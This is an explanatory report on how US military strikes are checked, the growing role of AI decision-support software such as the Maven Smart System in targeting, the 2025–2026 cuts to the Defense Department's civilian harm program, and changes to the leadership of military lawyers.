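# Cuts to US civilian harm programs and changes to military legal staff: their effect on checks on AI-assisted targeting

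## How a US strike is checked and where AI enters the process

In the military, targeting means choosing what to attack and matching a weapon to it. In the US armed forces, intelligence analysts, operations officers, lawyers and commanders all take part, and each has some chance to question a strike before it happens. AI software now does a growing share of the analysts' work. The US Department of Defense (the Department), which has also used the title Department of War since September 2025, has cut most of the staff who worked on preventing harm to civilians and has removed senior military lawyers. Even if the rules on AI stay the same, a bad recommendation from software is more likely to get through if fewer people apply those rules or if those people have less independence.

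### The law that binds any strike

The law of war, the international rules on conduct in armed conflict, applies to a strike in the same way whether an analyst or a computer program first proposed it. Three of its principles matter most in targeting. The definitions here follow the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US military's targeting manual.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at military objectives, which include enemy forces and their equipment. Another object qualifies if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage at the time. A school becomes a military objective when troops take up position in it and may stop being one when they leave, so a correct judgment depends on current facts.

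Even when a target is lawful, the proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule sets no numerical limit. Compliance depends on the harm expected before the attack, so a commander who received a poor estimate can comply and still kill a great many people.

Feasible precautions are the practical steps an attacker must take to reduce harm to civilians. They include checking that the target is what it appears to be, choosing a weapon that endangers fewer people, and giving a warning unless the attack depends on surprise. An attacker must also call off a strike once it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful.

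The procedure US forces use to meet these duties is mostly Department policy, which the Department can change. Commanders must follow the joint manual unless they judge that exceptional circumstances call for something else.

### One target, step by step

The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide targeting into six phases: the commander's guidance, target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision, execution, and assessment. The Joint Staff issued a new edition of its targeting manual in September 2024 as part of an effort to bring lessons on civilian harm into doctrine, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Defense Department's internal watchdog. The six phases are still the standard. In May 2026, the office's memorandum *Evaluation of U.S. Southern Command Joint Targeting Cycle* opened an inquiry into whether targeting operations in Southern Command's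 region, which includes Central and South America, had followed them.

Suppose analysts at Central Command, the combatant command (a headquarters for a region or function) that runs US operations in the Middle East, suspect that a warehouse on the edge of a town holds missiles. They open an electronic folder on the building and add its coordinates, imagery, a description of its use, and the reasons why destroying it would serve the commander's objectives. Much of this information comes from the Modernized Integrated Database, the Department's authoritative store of intelligence on military sites worldwide. The air, land or naval part of the force, a national agency or the commander's own staff can nominate the building as a target. These steps are all set by policy.

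The analysts must next establish that the building is a missile store. The principle of distinction requires this, but policy sets how they do it. If the commander sees a high risk of error, or suspects that civilians also use the site, intelligence agencies can vet the file. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because it would strain the agencies and leave less time for the risky cases. The commander keeps the authority to strike even if the agencies respond unfavorably. Under an older manual, a file without notes on possible collateral damage counted as incomplete and unfit for vetting, according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*. After any vetting, a validation board or similar body checks the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which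 are the orders on when US forces may use force.

Identification also depends on analysts and operators meaning the same thing by a word like "probable". The Joint Staff had the task of standardizing such terms across intelligence and operations, but the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the Joint Staff's work may not achieve the intended result. The office's classified advisory, *The DoD Should Standardize Terminology for Targeting*, covers the same problem.

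Then staff check the no-strike list, a register of places that international law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools, religious sites and embassies. The list itself is a policy measure, although the law often protects the places on it. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the regional combatant commander approves the list and should put a single coordinator in charge of it. The Defense Intelligence Agency supplies records on schools, religious and cultural sites, water systems and humanitarian facilities, and its medical intelligence center supplies records on hospitals.

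The no-strike list is reliable only if its entries are current. If the warehouse became a clinic two years ago and nobody updated the record, a search of the list won't identify the clinic. Target lists and no-strike lists are also stored in the same national database, so one outdated record can mislead both the person who proposes a target and the person who checks it.

The 2015 instruction also covers how to estimate civilian harm. Certified analysts start with tables of how far each weapon's effects reach, then work through up to five levels of analysis, the last of which uses population density to estimate casualties. Planners use these estimates to compare weapons and recommend the less damaging option, as Defense Daily has described. Commands now use a later, classified edition of the instruction. Proportionality is a legal duty, but the requirement that combatant commanders use this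 estimation method to inform it is a matter of policy.

The model may be inaccurate in some settings, and Defense Daily has reported a concern that it could systematically understate casualties. A bigger limit is that the estimate assumes the target has been identified correctly. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs of Staff reworded the method's first question to reflect that positive identification is not primarily the estimating analyst's job. If a building is identified as a missile store, the estimate therefore covers the people nearby. If the building is actually a dormitory, the people inside may not be counted.

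Until 2018, the Department's doctrine set a fixed number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed higher approval. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued in Defense Daily that without such a number, nothing forces a conversation about how much harm is acceptable. The Department responded that its estimation process is rigorous. Strikes that raise concerns beyond a command's own criteria still go up to the secretary of defense or the president.

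A judge advocate, or uniformed lawyer, reviews the choice of target and of the forces that will attack it. Under joint doctrine this lawyer must be "immediately available", and commanders at every level "should" consult one. The lawyer advises the commander, who makes the decision. The lawyer works from the same folder, imagery and casualty estimate as everyone else in the process.

The joint force commander, or a subordinate with delegated authority, approves, changes or rejects a ranked list of targets. Policy determines who holds that authority. The law requires the commander to judge proportionality, and doctrine does not allow a casualty figure alone to decide it.

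The unit that receives the order plans the attack in detail and confirms the target's identity again before it fires. If new information shows that the warehouse is not a lawful target, the law requires the attackers to cancel or suspend the strike. Afterwards, staff assess the physical damage, the weapon's performance and any collateral damage, and they recommend whether to strike again. Policy governs most of this work too, except that a federal statute requires the Department to have a policy on civilian casualties, including uniform standards for reviewing and investigating allegations.

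The process above is deliberate targeting, which is for targets that planners know about in advance. Dynamic targeting is for targets such as a missile launcher that appears on a road. Its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, usually completed within the current 24-hour period. The legal duties are the same, but there is far less time to meet them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general diligence but accept that analysts may know less about such a target before the strike. Coordination and approval may be much shorter when the aircraft that finds the launcher can also attack it.

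### What the Maven Smart System does

US forces combine data and manage targets on the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled platform built by Palantir. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, traces it to a 2017 project that used computer vision to sort drone footage. The platform has since taken in many more kinds of data, and in late 2024 it gained Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which helped commanders generate and rank lists of targets. The Department later barred Anthropic over its refusal to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and brought in OpenAI and other companies. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) also describes the system, drawing on the Department's own 2024 description.

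| Step | Maven's reported role | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Lists targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and ranks them by importance | Klare |
| Identification | Merges radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other data into one picture | Klare |
| No-strike check | None reported | |
| Estimate of civilian harm | None reported | |
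| Choice of weapon and unit | Picks the best-placed unit and proposes munitions and a line of attack | Klare |
| Legal review | None reported | |
| Approval | Helps move a strike through the chain of command | Chatham House |
| Strike | Lets a commander go from target to action on one screen | Klare |
| Assessment | Reviews damage reports and produces new target lists within minutes | Klare |

The empty rows may reflect secrecy, since Chatham House notes that outsiders do not know exactly how far US forces rely on Maven in Iran. If the rows are accurate, though, the software speeds up the start and end of the cycle, while people still do the civilian harm checks in the middle. Those people then have more targets to check each day, and unless more staff are added or they get tools of their own, each target receives less attention.

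Maven is a decision-support system that finds, ranks or recommends targets for people to decide on. It does not release weapons. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said of US practice that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Nothing in the public accounts of Maven contradicts this.

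But a person can make the final decision and still add little to it. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, quoted by Klare, warned that approval could become "a mere formality" because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. The military saw a version of this problem before the current generation of AI. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff encouraged commanders to automate targeting where possible, but cautioned them against relying on automation for expertise. In their example, a system automatically pulls in weather forecasts and passes them to someone who does not know how reliable they are or whether a forecaster has looked at them. That person may then base a risky decision on expired data. Records of what a building is used for can also go out of date, usually with worse results.

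### Three checks that catch different errors

Public argument about AI and targeting tends to run together three things that happen at different times and involve different people.

In a weapons legal review, a lawyer assesses whether a weapon can be used lawfully at all, including whether operators can direct it at a specific military objective. The review can stop a weapon that is indiscriminate by design or attach conditions to its use. Because it takes place only once per system, before the military acquires or uses it, it cannot prevent later errors such as a wrong entry on a target list. It is also hard to apply to decision-support software such as Maven, because the review is meant for weapons and Maven does not fire them.

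In the targeting cycle, judge advocates give legal advice on operations and strikes. A lawyer can notice that the evidence in the folder does not make the warehouse a military objective, that the expected harm looks excessive, or that the strike needs approval from a higher level. False information is much harder to spot if the folder is complete and consistent. A careful lawyer will ask how old the imagery is and who last confirmed what the building is for, but someone else has to be able to answer.

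The civilian harm mitigation and response (CHMR) program, which the Department began in 2022, was intended in large part to supply those answers. Some of its staff do civilian environment analysis, the study of where civilians live, work, learn and move in an area of operations. Others serve on red teams, which independently challenge a plan or a target identification. Assessment cells review reports of harm after strikes and look for patterns. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence (the Center) is a hub for the whole program. The Department of Defense's *Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2024) lists three functions for the Center: supporting commands directly, advising on policy and training, and doing research, including keeping an archive of data and lessons.

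In the warehouse case, an analyst of the civilian environment might know that a clinic had moved in. A red team might ask why a missile store has no guards and steady foot traffic. If the strike went ahead anyway, an assessment cell could trace the error to an old record, and the Center could warn other commands to look for similar ones. These staff are best placed to catch target misidentification, meaning a strike on a person or object wrongly believed to be a lawful target, because they do not start by assuming the folder is right.

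The civilian harm teams also only advise, and the commander decides. A map of civilian life helps only if it is finished before the strike and the targeting staff use it. This was a problem even near the program's peak, when the DoD Office of Inspector General found progress on policy for civilian environment analysis but a lack of command intelligence products that incorporated it. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report Revealing Violations* argues that without these teams, targeting decisions are more likely to rest on incomplete or outdated data. Its author works for the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group that wants the program restored. The argument follows from the teams' purpose, but the article does not measure how many errors they caught.

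### Why the Department created the civilian harm program

The program followed nearly two decades of US counterterrorism campaigns. The monitoring group Airwars estimated in 2021 that US operations had killed more than 20,000 civilians in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and several other countries, according to Just Security. Congress had already required a Defense Department-wide policy on civilian casualties in 2018. Press investigations of botched airstrikes in Afghanistan and Syria and demands from civil society groups then added pressure. In January 2022 the secretary of defense ordered a plan to address civilian harm.

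An earlier evaluation by the DoD Office of Inspector General suggests why another instruction to follow procedure would not have been enough. In May 2021 the office reported that Central Command and its subordinate commands had followed joint doctrine and their own directives before strikes, but had failed in how they documented and assessed reports of civilian casualties afterwards. Without complete records, Central Command could not develop and apply the right lessons. A command could therefore hit the wrong people even after following the required steps, and have difficulty finding out why.

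The resulting 2022 action plan, released on August 25, set out 11 objectives and 133 actions, to be finished by the end of September 2025. It drew on nine studies from the previous decade. One objective was to improve knowledge of the civilian environment in targeting. Another was to reduce misidentification and the cognitive biases behind it, such as the habit of reading new evidence as confirming what one already believes. The Center began work in April 2023, five months before the deadline the plan had set for it.

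The action plan is policy, but Congress put two parts of the wider program into statute. The Department must have a policy on civilian casualties, with a senior civilian official to oversee compliance, and it must operate the Center. The red teams and the civilian environment teams at the combatant commands are based on the action plan and the Department's own instructions.

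## What was cut from the civilian harm program and what remains

Since early 2025 the Department has lost or reassigned most of the civilian harm program's staff, while keeping, at least in name, the parts of the program that Congress wrote into law. The program had a little under 200 staff before the cuts. When the war with Iran began in February 2026, it had about two dozen, some of them part-time, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). As late as April 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not formally announced any decision on the program's future.

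The fullest public record is the evaluation that the DoD Office of Inspector General published in May 2026. Its evaluators worked from October 2024 to September 2025, so they saw the program near its peak and again after the first cuts. Officials in the Department's policy office refused to let them observe a steering committee meeting or use the tool that tracked the program's progress. Most of the later staffing figures come from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters and from an unreleased annual report by the Center. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes that report.

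### The state of the program in February 2025

By February 2025 the Department had a policy on civilian harm, a steering committee of senior officials and dedicated staff at most combatant commands. The Army had reopened a school for red teams. The Intercept reported that the Center had taught the basics of civilian harm mitigation to 212 people from the commands, the intelligence agencies, the State Department and elsewhere. According to the Daily Herald, its civilian staff included 12 veterans with backgrounds in fields such as targeting and intelligence.

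The program was behind schedule before the cuts. The DoD Office of Inspector General was told by 14 or 15 parts of the Department (its report gives both numbers) that they had trouble hiring qualified people. Civilian hiring was slow, and the Department had no established way to identify staff with the right skills. Most commands had set up cells to assess reports of harm, but few had practiced using them. Only three of ten commands could show that they had even partly addressed the civilian environment in their operational plans.

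The steering committee was part of the problem. It met seven times between December 2022 and December 2024 and did not settle which offices were responsible for which actions until that final month. Even then, some entries named only "combatant commands", so it was unclear who should do the work. The Joint Staff disputed this account and said it had checked the commands' progress reports itself, but it gave the inspector general no further evidence. One policy official conceded that the data in the tracking tool was incomplete and inaccurate.

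The inspector general found that none of the program's 11 objectives was fully complete in February 2025. The main text of the evaluation lists seven as mostly complete and four as partially complete, while Appendix B lists six as mostly complete and five as partially complete. The evaluation does not explain the difference, but the appendix is easier to check because it names each objective.

"Mostly complete" was also a generous grade, because an objective received it if more than half of its actions were complete or mostly complete, and an action could qualify even if the responsible offices were still working on it or running late. The objective on target misidentification and cognitive bias matters most for AI-assisted targeting, and Appendix B rates it only partially complete.

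These delays alone would probably not have made the plan fail. In February 2025 the inspector general thought that 10 of the 133 actions were at risk of missing the September deadline. By July, all 11 objectives were rated at risk because one or more of the responsible offices had stopped work. One office stopping was enough to lower an objective's rating, so the July ratings don't mean that work had stopped everywhere.

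The Department also had no agreed way to tell whether the program was working. In March 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Department set performance goals and measures for the program, but the Department did not agree. The program's staff losses are well documented, but without agreed measures there is much weaker evidence of what those staff had been achieving.

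### The February 2025 proposals and the poll of commanders

In February 2025 the policy office, then under an acting head, and the Army separately sent Hegseth options to eliminate the Center or shrink it significantly. The Army's acting secretary called the program redundant and recommended that Congress repeal the law behind it, Defense One reported. Unlike the policy office's proposal, the Army's would also have scrapped the 2022 action plan and DoDI 3000.17, the Department's instruction on civilian harm. Both offices were central to running the program. The policy office co-chaired the steering committee and served as its secretariat, and the Army hosted the Center.

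Around the same time, Hegseth polled the top commanders on three options: cut 65% of the staff but keep the program operating, keep only a small central office in Washington, or eliminate the program. Nine commanders chose the 65% cut. The leaders of the two commands responsible for nuclear weapons and cyber operations declined all three options and asked to keep the full program.

According to the memo Defense One cites, no commander chose elimination or the small central office, and nine accepted a deep cut when every option involved one. We can't tell from these choices what they would have picked if keeping the whole program had been an option. Defense One's summary that every commander rebuffed the idea of cuts therefore goes further than the memo supports.

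Central Command pressed to keep all 16 of its civilian harm staff and said that it needed at least nine to function. Even the mildest option, a 65% cut, would have left it with five or six if spread evenly. The command warned in a memo of "an increased risk of target misidentification and reduced battlespace awareness". Its commander at the time, General Erik Kurilla, was among several senior officers who appealed to Hegseth to keep the program.

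Central Command's warning deserves more weight than the vote count. The DoD Office of Inspector General noted that most of the combatant commands had not recently carried out strikes, but Central Command had years of experience with them. It gave the warning before the campaigns in Yemen and Iran. But it was defending its own staff, and the warning was a judgment about risk, not a measurement.

The Joint Staff sided with the commanders, disagreeing with the Army in correspondence that Defense One saw. The inspector general's report also supports this account. It lists the risks of eliminating the program's funding and staff, including failed strikes, damaged alliances and more civilian casualties. The Joint Staff noted in its comments on the draft that most of this passage came from its own "reclama", a formal request to reconsider a decision.

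Other officers and officials had also spoken well of the work. Matt Isler, a retired Air Force brigadier general who had helped run the air campaign against Islamic State, rejected the argument that reducing civilian deaths held US forces back. He wrote in a post quoted by The Spokesman-Review that it "focuses combat effects on the enemy". Two of Trump's nominees expressed support at their confirmations, according to Hunke, who works for the Center for Civilians in Conflict. General Dan Caine, now chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the commands saw positive effects from the program. Elbridge Colby, who became under secretary for policy, agreed that preventing civilian deaths enhances national security.

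### Cuts without a decision

Hegseth did not announce a choice between the options, but the program began to shrink almost at once. One command official told the DoD Office of Inspector General that the command had largely given up its civilian harm staff and functions as of March 2025. Another did not want to spend money on a program that might soon change. In April, five current and former officials told The Intercept (2025) about efforts to close or shrink offices across the Department.

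Closing the Center outright required a change in the law. On May 2, 2025, 14 senators wrote to Hegseth that neither he nor the president had the authority to abolish it (Ossoff, Welch and colleagues, 2025). On May 29 the Department asked Congress to repeal the statute. In 2026, Just Security described the Center as still active in law but much weaker in practice.

The budget was easier to change. In June 2025 the Department's estimates for fiscal year 2026, which began that October, cut the program's funding and eliminated positions at the combatant commands, the military departments, the policy office and the Joint Staff. Several shared parts of the program also stopped:

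- The steering committee had not met since December 2024, as of September 2025.
- The Army ended its funding for red team instructors. The Joint Staff later said that it and the Center were exploring replacement training with a center at the University at Albany.
- The Army also stopped paying for the data management platform, which was meant to hold reports of civilian harm, investigations, records of condolence payments and lessons learned in one place.

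The inspector general's report describes the lost platform in two ways. According to the main text, it was on track for first use on October 1, 2025. According to Appendix B, users who tested it found it unusable, with significant problems in its interfaces and data management. The Army had finished three of five planned test releases, so the Department gave up a tool that did not yet work but might have later. The Department still has no common record. Such a record would be an obvious place to look for repeated errors, including several bad strikes that trace back to the same outdated database or targeting software.

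Some civilian harm work continued after the cuts began. Indo-Pacific Command finished its own instruction on civilian harm in May 2025. DoDI 3000.17 remained in force, as did the Joint Staff's instruction of July 2024 and the revisions to joint doctrine. The Joint Staff said that it still worked with the Center and gave commands material on past incidents, including training on cognitive bias. The Center's remaining staff also kept working, partly on AI tools for describing the civilian environment. But commands still need people to carry out written policies, and officials told The Intercept that the Center could not investigate major incidents.

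### How many people are left

The published staff figures differ mostly because they cover different groups. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*, a radio report by Fadel and Bowman (August 31, 2026), put the original program at more than 150 people. The Center for Civilians in Conflict found that the Department had hired more than 160 people by the end of 2024, according to Just Security.

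| Group counted | Before the cuts | After the cuts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole program | A little under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time | Defense One |
| Whole program | More than 160 | About 10% of the original size | Just Security |
| Whole program | More than 150 | About two dozen | Fadel and Bowman |
| The Center | 40, including troops and contractors | 9 (seven civilians, two military) | The Intercept |
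| The Center | Nearly 40 | 7 | Just Security |
| Central Command | 16 | 1 | Defense One |
| Central Command | 10 | 1 | The Intercept |

The best estimate of the whole program's size before the cuts is probably just under 200. In April 2026 Colby described 70 people as 35% of the program, which implies a total of 200. The lower figures may leave out contractors, troops or unfilled posts, although none of the sources states this explicitly. ProPublica (2026) put the cut at about 90%, and a fall from just under 200 to two dozen is roughly 88%.

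The Center had 40 staff in January 2025 and nine at the end of the year, according to its annual report. Two officials told The Intercept in mid-2026 that the number had not changed. Just Security puts the number at seven, probably because it counts only the civilians and leaves out the two military members.

The two starting figures for Central Command are harder to explain. Admiral Cooper gave 10, while the command gave 16 in its reply to the 2025 poll. The 16 may have been the number of approved posts and the 10 the number of people in them, which would fit the program's trouble with hiring. In both accounts, one person remained. Megan Rose, one of the reporters who uncovered the poll, said in the radio report that the command had lost everyone, but according to the published article, one person was left.

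If nine of the two dozen remaining staff work at the Center, about 15 are left for all the combatant commands, the Joint Staff, the policy office and the military departments. Several commands lost their whole teams, according to Just Security. Southern Command, for example, had no way to receive reports of civilian casualties when Airwars tried to send it evidence after the US attack on Venezuela in January 2026, The Intercept found. The Pentagon told Airwars to send the material to the Center, which by then had nine people and no working database.

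Funding fell by a similar proportion. Before the cuts, the Center cost about $7 million a year and civilian harm work across the commands about $80 million, officials told Defense One. A 2024 staffing study estimated that carrying out the action plan would cost $72.8 million. For fiscal year 2026, Congress provided $11.6 million labeled "conflict operations analysis", even though the Department had asked for cuts, according to information obtained by the Center for Civilians in Conflict. That is about 16% of the study's estimate. It would more than cover the Center's old budget, but Just Security could not establish whether the Department had spent any of it on civilian harm work. The Department's request for fiscal year 2027 appears to contain no dedicated funding.

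### The dispute over what the law requires

The Department says the cuts were legal. The disagreement is about how much an agency has to do to satisfy two statutes.

Federal law (10 U.S.C. 184) requires the Department of Defense to operate the Center. In December 2025 Colby told the DoD Office of Inspector General that the Department was complying because, "despite recent restructuring", the Center still had dedicated full-time staff. The inspector general replied that the statute also assigns the Center specific tasks. The law gives the Center nine purposes, and the Department had designed the abandoned data platform to help meet three of them.

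A note to 10 U.S.C. 134 requires the Department to have a civilian casualty policy and a senior official to oversee it. Colby argued that the Department had complied by naming the deputy under secretary for policy as that official. According to the inspector general, naming someone is not enough, because the official must also "develop, coordinate, and oversee compliance with" the policy. The policy must include a way for the public to submit allegations, uniform standards for investigating them, and a process for learning from past incidents.

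The Department wrote DoDI 3000.17 to meet this second requirement. The policy was supposed to take effect through the phases of the 2022 action plan. Once offices stopped carrying out the plan, they no longer had many of the people and tools needed to follow the instruction. The inspector general concluded that the Department "may not comply" with the instruction, and therefore may not comply with the law that requires it.

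That wording is more cautious than some later accounts of it. Just Security wrote that the inspector general had found that the Department was violating its policy and federal law. Representative Adam Smith, the top Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll at a hearing in May 2026, "You are in violation of the law right now." The Joint Staff maintained that the Department's components continued to meet their statutory requirements, but it offered no additional evidence, and the inspector general did not adopt its position.

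Based on the statutory text as both sides describe it, the inspector general has the better argument, because the list of purposes in 10 U.S.C. 184 would have no effect if any full-time staff were enough. But the inspector general did not cite a minimum staff size or budget in either statute, so the Department might be able to comply by having nine people do a little of everything on the list. It could also rewrite DoDI 3000.17 to require less, as long as it kept the elements Congress specified. The statutes therefore protect the existence of a Center and a policy much better than they protect the civilian environment teams and red teams.

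Wes Bryant, the Center's former chief of civilian harm assessments, told The Intercept that Hegseth's team had kept a small part of the program mostly "to be able to say they are following the law". Bryant lost his job after speaking out about the cuts and is not a neutral source, but a current defense official who heard his criticisms agreed with them.

The inspector general, who can recommend changes but can't order them, asked for a plan for complying with both statutes, including the staff and tools required and the risks the Department was accepting. Colby rejected the need for a plan, and the recommendation was still unresolved when the report came out. In the summer of 2026, Crow, Warren and eight other Democratic lawmakers sent Hegseth 20 questions, including a request for current staff and funding numbers, and set a deadline of July 9. A Pentagon spokesperson told ProPublica only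 that the Department would reply to the lawmakers directly.

### The proposal to rebuild with 70 staff

By the time the inspector general's report appeared, Colby had proposed a partial reversal. Defense One reported that in April 2026 he sent Hegseth a memo with a single option, a program of 70 full-time staff. The plan would let all the regional commands rebuild their teams and would move the Center from the Army, which had wanted to close it, to the Joint Staff, which had defended it. Officials expected the move to give the Center more influence and help it work with the Navy and Air Force. The commanders Hegseth had polled a year earlier supported the plan.

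Seventy people is 35% of the old program, so Colby was in effect proposing the option that nine commanders had chosen in early 2025. But the Department would now have to rebuild teams it could have kept. It's unclear how many of the 70 would work on strikes before they happen. Colby justified keeping this many people by citing investigations of civilian harm, reports to Congress and payments to those harmed, which mainly concern what happens after a strike. A program built mainly around those duties could answer much of the legal criticism and still add little to the checks on targets that software recommends.

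Fadel and Bowman, whose sources gave roughly the same staff number, reported that Hegseth had not yet approved the proposal as of August 31, 2026. It is not clear whether he has approved it since. Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the United States sent no delegation to a September meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians in combat, part of an effort it had co-founded. Congress is another possible route. A guide to the fiscal year 2027 defense bill by JINSA (2026), a Washington think tank, lists an item on "Civilian Harm Mitigation Investigations" under oversight of the war with Iran, though the item's title suggests it concerns investigations more than staffing.

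Colby had also promised two reviews, one of the Center by the end of January 2026 and one of the Department's civilian harm policy by the end of December 2026. The April memo may have resulted from the first review. The second could matter more, because it could change what DoDI 3000.17 requires of the commands. Even with Hegseth's approval, the new posts could take a long time to fill. The Department struggled to recruit for this work when the program was growing and had money, and many of the people it trained have since left or moved to other jobs.

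## What changed for military lawyers

The military's uniformed lawyers avoided cuts on the scale of those to the civilian harm program. In late 2025 the Air Force and the Navy each had slightly more of them than a year earlier. The changes were mostly to their leadership and to how the Department organizes its legal work. In 2025 Hegseth dismissed two of the three Judge Advocates General, the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and approved the loan of up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department. In 2026 he ordered two reviews of the military's legal offices. The Department does not appear to have published the results of either.

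### The dismissals of February 2025

On February 21, 2025, Hegseth removed the top lawyers, or Judge Advocates General (TJAGs), of the Air Force and the Army, Lieutenant General Charles Plummer and Lieutenant General Joseph Berger. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other senior officers lost their posts in the same round of firings. The Navy's top lawyer, Vice Admiral Christopher French, had retired a few weeks earlier, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?* *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers* (West, 2026), a paper for the nonprofit Protect Democracy, also counts two firings and describes the Navy retirement as early. Neither source gives a reason for the retirement.

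Other reports, including *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected* (Rutledge, 2026), say that Hegseth fired all three. The confusion probably comes from the Department's announcement that evening, which asked for nominations to all three posts and could easily have made two dismissals and a vacancy look like three dismissals. The count of two is more convincing because it comes with a specific account of how the Navy post became vacant.

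Two days later Hegseth told Fox News that he wanted lawyers who give "sound constitutional advice" and don't try to be roadblocks. The next day he told reporters that he meant roadblocks to orders from the commander in chief. He did not point to any advice from Plummer or Berger that had blocked a lawful order. Fifteen months later, Steven Lepper, a retired Air Force major general and military lawyer, said in Military Times' *Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system* (2026) that Hegseth had offered no evidence of lawyers getting in the way of rapid battlefield decisions.

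An older grievance about the rules of engagement may explain more. At his confirmation hearing, Hegseth complained that restrictive rules had made enemies harder to defeat. Some military lawyers had raised related concerns. Lieutenant General Charles Pede, a former Army Judge Advocate General, warned in 2021 that nearly 20 years of counterterrorism had accustomed commanders and their lawyers to rules much tighter than the law of war.

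But lawyers don't set those rules, as Charles Dunlap, a former deputy Judge Advocate General of the Air Force, pointed out in Lawfire's *Is independent, nonpartisan legal advice from military lawyers on the chopping block?*. Commanders and civilian leaders write the rules of engagement, and lawyers advise on them. Hegseth could have loosened the rules without replacing anyone, and the administration had already given commanders more freedom to launch airstrikes without approval from Washington, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

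The February 21 changes did not remove a lawyer from any targeting team. Judge Advocates General advise the leaders of their services on matters such as personnel, legislation and litigation, and they are outside the chain of command that runs combat operations. They affect targeting through the lawyers they supervise. The Air Force's Judge Advocate General, for example, directs all of the service's judge advocates and oversees about 4,500 legal staff, according to the official U.S. Air Force biography *Major General Christopher A. Eason*.

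### The successors and their rank

By law, the president can nominate a Judge Advocate General only if a board of officers has recommended that person. Hegseth said he would "open up" the process because past holders of the post had been "chosen by each other". Richard Harding, the Air Force's Judge Advocate General from 2010 to 2014, disputed this. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that more than 90% of a typical board's members are not lawyers and that usually only one is a judge advocate. It is unclear what, if anything, Hegseth changed about the process.

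The Army's new judge advocate general was Bobby Christine, a major general in the Army National Guard who was then general counsel of the National Guard Bureau. He had been a US attorney during Trump's first term and was still a district attorney in Georgia. Trump nominated him on June 19, 2025, and he took office on July 1, according to NAFUSA's *Bobby Christine Named U.S. Judge Advocate General* (2025), a notice from an association of former US attorneys.

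The Air Force took much longer. Major General Rebecca Vernon, the deputy since 2022, filled in for eight months and then stepped down. In October, Defense One's *Hegseth fired the Air Force's top lawyer* (2025) reported that Trump had not yet nominated anyone for either of the service's top two legal jobs. On December 15, the White House sent the Senate its nomination of Christopher Eason, a brigadier general in the Oklahoma National Guard and a senior federal prosecutor in civilian life. The Oklahoma National Guard (2026) announced his confirmation on February 18, so the Air Force went almost a year without a confirmed top lawyer.

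In the Navy, an acting successor served until August 2025, when a two-star Marine general took over the duties, according to West. In November 2026, Hegseth announced Rear Admiral Jonathan Stephens as the nominee for the Navy's deputy post. Hegseth had commissioned his personal lawyer into the Navy's legal corps in March 2025.

Nothing in Christine's or Eason's background shows that he would change his legal advice to please the administration. Eason has about 20 years' experience as a judge advocate. Dunlap had predicted that many people in and out of uniform would see any replacement as a political loyalist, whatever the person's record. That perception is harmful because lower-ranking lawyers may become more cautious if they believe their chief is a loyalist, but the prediction concerns the replacements' reputation rather than the advice they would give.

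Hegseth also said the posts would carry two stars instead of three, which he presented as a way to curb the growing number of generals. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, several Judge Advocates General warned against torturing detainees, but they then had only two stars and were often too junior to attend senior officials' discussions of the subject. Congress responded by requiring a third star, which West dates to 2008. Congress made the third star optional in 2016, though the services kept it until 2025.

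The change may not be permanent, because in March 2026 Hegseth agreed to consider Judge Advocates General for three-star rank if the head of their military department recommends it.

Another departure came in July 2026, when Brigadier General Eric Widmar, the legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, decided to retire nearly a year before the end of his term. Widmar told Rutledge that he was leaving "for personal reasons" after two years of living apart from his wife. Current and former senior officers called the departure a break with precedent and part of a worrying pattern. They may be right about the pattern, but nothing in the reporting contradicts Widmar's explanation, so his retirement is weak evidence of pressure on lawyers.

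### What the independence statutes protect

Federal law protects uniformed lawyers' ability to give independent legal advice, a protection that most government lawyers lack. Nearly identical provisions for the Army, Navy and Air Force (10 U.S.C. 7037, 8088 and 9037) bar any officer or employee of the Department of Defense from interfering with the Judge Advocate General's ability to give such advice to the service's leaders. They also bar interference with the ability of judge advocates serving with military units to advise commanders independently, which is the protection that matters most for strikes.

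General counsels have no equivalent protection. They are the senior civilian lawyers of the Department and of each military department. The president appoints them, and their secretary assigns their work. Dunlap argues that an administration can already turn to them if it wants advice from lawyers who share its politics, and that Congress deliberately made the uniformed lawyers different.

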